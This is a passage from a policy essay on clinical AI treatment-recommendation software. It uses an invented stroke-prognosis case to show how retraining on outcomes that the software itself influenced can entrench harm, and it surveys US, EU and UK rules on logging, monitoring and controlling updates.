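The label sources show why version 1 gave these patients only a 28% chance of walking. Its developer had trained it at another hospital, where about half of such patients got intensive rehabilitation. The update log lists the reason for version 2 as "version 1 overestimated recovery after earlier stroke". But the version flag shows that this correction was based entirely on outcomes from 200 patients treated under version 1, 160 of whom didn't get rehabilitation because version 1 advised against it. The auditor then runs version 2 on sealed test records from before the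 software arrived. It predicts a 23% chance of walking for a group in which 35% walked.

The prediction was self-fulfilling, and retraining reinforced it. One doubt is that doctors may have overridden the advice for the fittest patients. But most of the override reasons were "place free on rehabilitation ward", which has little to do with a patient's health, and the 35% recovery rate matches the rate before the software. There were only 40 such patients in the first year, so the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 50%. The auditor recommends offering intensive rehabilitation to this group again and keeping the affected labels out of training. If places are short, the hospital could allocate them by lottery, which would also provide a fair comparison.

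A test of the model's accuracy would have missed this. If the software classed everyone in this group as unlikely to walk, the number it classed correctly would have risen from 130 of 200 patients before deployment to 157 of 200 under version 2. Dolin and colleagues accept that hospitals should also track patient outcomes. If this hospital had applied their first test to the share of patients who walked, with a tolerance of five percentage points, the 12-point fall in the first year would not have been statistically significant (p = 0.06), but the fall over the two years combined would have been (p = 0.03). By then another 27 people would have lost the chance to walk unaided. A large fall in a small group is therefore a reason to examine the records before the fall becomes significant.

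### Evidence on current practice

Few manufacturers publish how they will monitor their products. Dolin and colleagues cite a finding that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. That figure comes from a 2024 review of public summaries for 692 devices. The summaries for 62 devices (9.0%) included a prospective study for surveillance after approval. A study is narrower than a plan, and a manufacturer may monitor its device without mentioning it in the summary, so the share with some kind of plan could be well above 9%.

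*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a short blog post, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinician oversight after launch. The post does not name the review, and its headline overstates the finding, because a hospital can have oversight that its researchers didn't write about. The finding is weak evidence that hospitals lack oversight, but it is a good reason to ask them what oversight they have.

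The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports that about a quarter of surveyed hospitals were using FDA-cleared imaging AI in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting and monitoring. Those data are now four years old and do not cover treatment recommendations. Practice also varies among well-resourced hospitals. Becker's Hospital Review's *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance* describes a study that found thorough review procedures at some academic centres, while at others one person chose the models, without consistent evaluation requirements.

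### What clinicians need to know about the evidence

A doctor who sees "start drug A" should be able to find out why the software recommends it. If the recommendation rests on a randomised trial, she needs to know whether the trial included patients like hers. If it rests on observational records, she needs to know which reasons for treatment the analysts could not adjust for. If it rests on the system's own past outcomes, she needs to know how those patients were treated and how often the software's advice determined their treatment.

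In the invented hospital, version 2 displayed a 23% chance of walking. If it had also shown that 160 of the 200 patients behind this figure received no intensive rehabilitation, and that 35% of the 40 who received it walked, a doctor would have had good reason to question the advice.

Clinicians often can't find out how an AI device was studied. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined every AI device that the FDA cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. For most of them, neither the public summary nor a peer-reviewed paper gave the design or timing of a study. Manufacturers that did report these had mostly relied on retrospective observational studies.

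Developers may also offer the wrong kind of information. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on the output, while the experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance measures. The sample is small, but an AUC would not have revealed the missing rehabilitation.

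Information helps only if clinicians can act on it. Duke Health AI Evaluation & Governance Program's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that sets four conditions for real oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. Time is often the hardest of these to provide. BMJ Future Health (2026) objects that regulators' preferred safeguard, having a clinician approve each output, relies on people who already have no time or attention to spare. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, illustrate the problem with a fictional nurse, based on real nurses' experiences, who uses at least eight kinds of AI in one shift and spends much of her time correcting their output. A clear label on the evidence therefore cannot replace an audit. The doctors in the invented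 hospital could not see the problem because they saw one patient at a time and it was visible only across 200 patients.

### Research or quality improvement?

In the United States, whether recording treatment outcomes counts as research affects whether patients get the protections of the Common Rule, which covers federally funded research on people. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Evans and Whicher (2018), in *What Should Oversight of Clinical Decision Support Systems Look Like?*, argue that using software to advise on one patient's treatment generally isn't research under this definition. They say developing and validating the model might be, and so might evaluating the outcomes of patients whose treatment it influenced.

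Many hospitals treat such work as quality improvement, as NYU does with its randomised tests of alerts. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a hospital whose ethics committee classed an AI deployment as a "practice study", so the hospital could deploy the tool without a formal trial protocol. The tool was optional and did not alter clinical decisions, so it is a poor precedent for systems that recommend treatments.

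Evans and Whicher prefer a third category, the "learning activity", which combines care with learning how to improve it. They want more oversight of these systems than ordinary care receives, including an independent national body to monitor data quality and model validation. They would make compliance compulsory, because developers' incentives do not always match patients' interests.

This seems better than forcing outcome feedback into either of the older categories, quality improvement or research. A hospital that retrains a model for its own use may be doing the first, and one that does the same work to publish it may be doing the second, but the risk to patients is the same. The level of protection should depend on that risk. Withholding treatment advice at random requires much more protection, as the discussion of holdout sets showed, than checking past advice for harm, which requires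 little more than notice and good security.

### Notice, privacy and the right to opt out

Evans and Whicher say clinicians should tell patients how they arrived at a recommendation and how the patients' data might be used in recommendations for others. A poster in the waiting room could explain how data might be used, but not how a clinician arrived at a particular patient's recommendation.

Removing names does not always prevent patients from being identified. If software bases its advice on three earlier patients with a rare disease, a doctor may recognise them, and a patient who hears the reasoning may learn something about a neighbour. The hospital could withhold results for very small groups, but auditors would still need to see them because averages can hide harm to those groups.

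Letting patients opt out respects their choice, but it can bias the data. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients belong to a minority that distrusts the hospital, and half of them opt out, compared with 5% of the other patients. In the minority, 30 of the 100 who opt out recover, as do 50 of the 100 who stay, so the true recovery rate is 40% but the recorded rate is 50%. Among the other 800 patients, 60% recover whether or not they opt out. The recorded overall rate is about 59% instead of 56%, a small error, but the recorded gap between the minority and everyone else is 10 points instead of 20.

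One argument is that patients who benefit from earlier patients' experience should contribute their own, at least to safety checks. The opposing argument is that patients who cannot refuse may avoid the hospital or withhold information, which would harm them and could distort the record even more. A reasonable compromise is to let patients refuse to have their data used for retraining or shared with vendors, while the hospital still uses it to check for harm. If patients can also refuse these checks, the hospital should at least count the refusals in each group. In the example, the hospital would know from that count that the minority's recovery rate could be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

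Patients should also hear about harm when an audit finds it. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) proposes a framework that includes incident investigation, communication with patients and routes to redress. Telling patients can be difficult. In the invented audit, 340 patients went without intensive rehabilitation over two years on the software's advice, and about 51 of them would have walked with it. Nobody can identify those 51, so the hospital would have to tell all 340, and might offer them rehabilitation late.

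### What openness costs

A complete trail could enable **surveillance of clinicians**, because it records who rejected which recommendation and how quickly. Managers could use this to rank staff, and doctors who expect that may accept advice they doubt, which would also distort the data. The proposal described earlier, to estimate each clinician's capability from overrides, shows that such uses are plausible. A hospital could replace names with codes in routine analyses and allow investigators to identify a clinician only after a serious incident.

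**Legal exposure** gives clinicians and hospitals a reason to record less. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, an interview study, participants were unsure who would be responsible if AI-influenced care harmed a patient. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the American Medical Association wants to divide responsibility among physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. A log could help divide it fairly. It might show that a doctor dismissed a correct warning, but it could also help defend a doctor who never saw the warning, like the clinicians in the comparison group at Penda.

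Trade secrets can prevent a hospital from checking a product. A guest column in Clinical Leader (2026) describes a tool whose design and validation data were proprietary, so health systems could do little to assess it before deployment. The column recommends that research organisations negotiate a contractual right to audit such tools, and hospitals could do the same. Vendors have a fair interest in protecting their code, but the auditor in the stroke example needed only the hospital's own records, the sources of the training labels, the reason for the update and a way to run the model on sealed data.

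## Legal duties to log, monitor and control updates

The auditor in the stroke example could find the harm because the hospital had kept treatment entries, label sources and an update log. As of December 2026, no American, EU or British rule clearly requires a hospital to keep all three, though some binding rules cover parts of such a record. Regulators have also issued guidance, which explains how they read the law but usually lets companies comply in other ways. Consultation papers and proposed rules create no duties.

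### Which software American law covers

The FDA regulates decision support only if it is a medical device. A 2016 federal statute excludes software that meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions, not a patient's.
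- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA updated its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency considers whether software supports a professional's judgment or replaces it. Software that recommends amlodipine and shows the blood pressure readings and guideline behind the advice could well be exempt, but a model that shows a 23% chance of walking with no explanation of the estimate probably would not be.

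The FDA's rules on updates and incident reports do not apply to exempt software. But a doctor who can check the reasoning behind one of the software's recommendations may still be unable to tell how patients do when doctors follow its recommendations.

### Change control plans

A device maker normally needs a new FDA authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has also allowed makers to describe future updates in a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those updates without a new submission. FDA guidance recommends that the plan describe the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks.

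How well a plan protects patients depends largely on the test each update must pass. Suppose the maker of the stroke software had promised to install a retrained version only if predicted and actual recovery rates differed by at most two percentage points in every patient group. Version 2 would have passed on the records from version 1's year, because it predicted a 23% chance of walking for patients with an earlier stroke and 23% of them had walked. It would have failed on records from before the software arrived, when 35% of them had walked.

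A maker could therefore follow an authorised plan and still carry out naive retraining. An FDA reviewer might object to the first test, but the statute does not require test records that the software has not influenced.

### Incident reports and health records

Makers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, as well as some malfunctions, usually within 30 days. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker.

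These duties are binding, but they depend on someone suspecting a problem with the device. The patient-safety nonprofit ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. In the stroke hospital, probably nobody would have filed a report, because every patient who failed to walk again already had a poor prognosis.

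Under a federal rule published in 2024, certified health record software must let users see 31 facts about a predictive model that the software's developer supplies, including how the developer tested the model and plans to update it. For simpler decision support based on fixed rules, the software must also let staff export the advice, what the user did and any comments, with the user, date and location. This feedback record has no entry for the patient's outcome.

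The government has proposed cutting these requirements back in a rule known as HTI-5. ECRI said in its February 2026 response that the rule would remove more than half of the certification criteria, including requirements on decision support. The proposal changes nothing until the health department issues a final rule.

### What the FDA has asked

The FDA's *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), a request for public comment issued in September, includes a question about the best ways of incorporating "clinical outcomes and user feedback into model updates". It has no question about how to allow for the model's own influence on those outcomes.

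The FDA received more than 100 replies, according to MedTech Dive. Patients wanted stronger reporting after devices are sold, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules. According to 24x7 magazine, the American Hospital Association asked the agency to concentrate on higher-risk devices and to address hospitals' lack of resources.

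A second consultation followed in August 2026 with FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that the agency says is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper sorts software by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Arnold & Porter describe ideas for monitoring, such as repeating benchmark tests and having clinicians review samples of the output. For updates, the options range from the maker's own documentation to FDA authorisation before each change. The paper also covers changes that another company makes to an underlying model, which the device's maker might not notice.

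The most important question in the paper is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for better monitoring afterwards. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. Lenz adds that current quality rules require makers to re-verify a released device when they change its design, but generative AI can drift without any distinct change. The FDA may need new legal powers to carry out some of its monitoring ideas. The law firm Covington (2026) points out that the paper also leaves open which generative AI functions count as devices.

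The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Groups representing doctors and hospitals say makers should be responsible for safety and performance because they are best equipped to evaluate the tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The telehealth group ATA Action also wants makers held accountable, and it supports change control plans (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-way sorting by risk but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026).

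Although makers know their models best, hospitals usually hold the records of treatments and outcomes. A maker with sole responsibility for monitoring could therefore track its model's accuracy without ever learning how patients fared.

The agency plans to turn some of this into guidance. Its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include finishing its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use and drafting guidance on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

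### The ECRI contract

On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work two weeks earlier. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that he was looking for hospitals to help develop the method but gave no timetable or contract value. Yesil's blog post *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (2026) mentions 12 months of data, public dashboards and recruitment of hospitals until March 2027.

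Combining hospitals' data would help detect harm in small groups of patients. In the stroke example, the fall in the share of patients who walked was not statistically significant after one year. If a second hospital had recorded the same results, the same test on the combined data would have given a significant result (p = 0.01).

But this works only if the system collects outcomes. Yesil writes that the aim is to catch drift and integration errors before they harm patients, but does not mention collecting data on patients' outcomes. Pennic (2026), in *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*, reports another FDA contract, worth $1.29 million, for developing a panel of AI judges to assess radiology reports from a million examinations. That project could improve the reports without showing whether patients benefit.

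### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit provisions on logging and feedback. It classifies a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale, and most software that informs treatment decisions needs such an assessment.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Maker | A system that can automatically log events throughout its lifetime |
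| 15 | Maker | For systems that keep learning, measures against feedback loops |
| 26 | Hospital or other user | Following the instructions, human oversight, monitoring, telling the maker about serious incidents, and keeping logs for at least six months |
| 72 | Maker | Collecting and analysing data on performance throughout the system's lifetime |

The four articles do not yet apply to AI that is high-risk because it is a medical device. The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies them to such AI from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would move that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Emergency triage software is also on a separate list with earlier dates, so its makers and users should check the current consolidated text. Another Commission proposal, from December 2025, would stop most of the high-risk requirements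 from applying directly to medical devices.

Article 15 comes closest of any provision to covering naive retraining, because it requires makers to reduce the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". The requirement fits the stroke software, whose low estimates led to poor outcomes that shaped the next version. It fits the septic shock model less well, because that model's warnings were accurate and prevented the events they predicted. It is also debatable whether a model that stays fixed between yearly retrainings "continues to learn" in the Act's sense.

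Article 26's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short for judging treatments. In the earlier comparison of an operation with tablets, the operation looked worse at 30 days and better at two years. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could not link deaths at two years to the system's advice unless it had copied that advice into the patients' records.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies, regardless of what happens to the AI Act. It requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale and keep their clinical evaluations up to date. It defines clinical benefit in terms of outcomes that matter to patients, but also counts positive effects on how doctors manage patients' care. A manufacturer might therefore satisfy the regulation with evidence that its system improves doctors' decisions, without any data on survival or recovery.

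### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. In Great Britain, rules in force since June 2025 require makers to run a monitoring system for each medical device and report serious incidents to the regulator, the MHRA. In England, an NHS safety standard requires organisations that deploy health software to assess its risks, keep a hazard log and appoint a clinician to oversee this work. Officials from the MHRA and the US FDA have discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*, but these discussions do not change existing duties.

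### A hospital retrains a model it bought

Suppose the stroke hospital had retrained the software itself, using its own patients' outcomes and without involving the maker. Its duties would depend on where it was:

| | United States | European Union | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the new version | The FDA, if the software is a device and the change is significant, unless an authorised plan covers it | An outside assessment body, if the change is significant, unless the exemption for in-house devices applies | The hospital, after a safety assessment; device rules may also apply |
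| What the hospital must log | No general federal duty to log each recommendation | The system's logs, once the AI Act's rules apply | Hazards, but not each recommendation |
| Who reports serious harm | The hospital and the maker | The maker, after hearing from the hospital | The maker |

The hardest question is who counts as the maker after an update. In the EU, an organisation that modifies a device in ways that may affect its compliance takes on the maker's duties. The AI Act has a similar rule for substantial changes, but it exempts changes that the original maker planned and had assessed in advance. A hospital can avoid some of these duties if it uses the device only in-house and can justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. That may be difficult if the device is a modified version of a product already on the market.

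American law is less clear. A change control plan can include retraining at individual hospitals, but the plan belongs to the maker, so a hospital that retrains the model on its own can't assume the plan covers it. If the hospital makes a significant change outside the plan, the maker's authorisation probably doesn't extend to the new version. It is uncertain how far the FDA would pursue a hospital that used such a model only on its own patients.

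The simplest solution is for the maker and the hospital to sign a contract before any retraining. The contract could require the maker to approve each version, the hospital to supply outcomes and treatment records, and both to keep the update log. Schabacker also advises hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to take a device offline.

### Should the law require outcomes?

None of these rules generally requires a hospital or maker to measure whether treatment recommendations improve patients' outcomes. They also do not state how to account for the software's influence on the outcomes it learns from, although Article 15 will require makers of some systems to address part of this problem.

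One reason to require monitoring of patient outcomes is that voluntary evidence is so scarce, as the review *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found. Another is that accuracy checks are a poor substitute, since they made the stroke software's harmful update look like an improvement. The case becomes stronger if the FDA does accept more uncertainty before sale, because monitoring only accuracy would leave regulators just as uncertain about whether patients benefit.

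Opponents can object to the cost, because studies of outcomes such as strokes need more patients than most hospitals could follow. Paragon Health Institute (2025), a think tank, warns against raising compliance costs where variable AI output endangers nobody. A crude requirement could also do harm. A regulator that judged the septic shock model by its recorded outcomes would mistake prevented cases for false alarms and might order the hospital to switch off a helpful model.

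These arguments are strong against requiring an outcome study for every device, but weaker against a narrower duty. Paragon itself considers it a regulatory failure if rules don't adequately address systems that keep updating themselves from observed outcomes. A reasonable rule would cover software that guides serious treatment decisions and learns from the results. Whoever retrains the software would have to record the treatments patients received, mark outcomes that earlier versions may have influenced, and explain how the new version accounts for that influence. Regulators could reserve trials and holdout sets for cases where records can't show whether the advice is safe. They could also pool results from small hospitals.

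Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, argued in a 2026 opinion piece that Congress should create a separate regulatory framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he opposes both regulating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated, and that three experts RAPS interviewed supported his plan.

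The idea is appealing because these centres often have the patients, records and statisticians to evaluate a model locally, and requiring a full commercial application for every retraining could discourage them from correcting faults. But a centre that approves its own models may overlook its own mistakes, and as noted earlier, some centres have left the choice of models to one person. Outside audits and a duty to report outcomes would reduce that risk. Congress would also have to decide whether a purchased model that a centre retrains counts as one it developed, and what should happen when a smaller hospital without a research team wants to use the retrained model.
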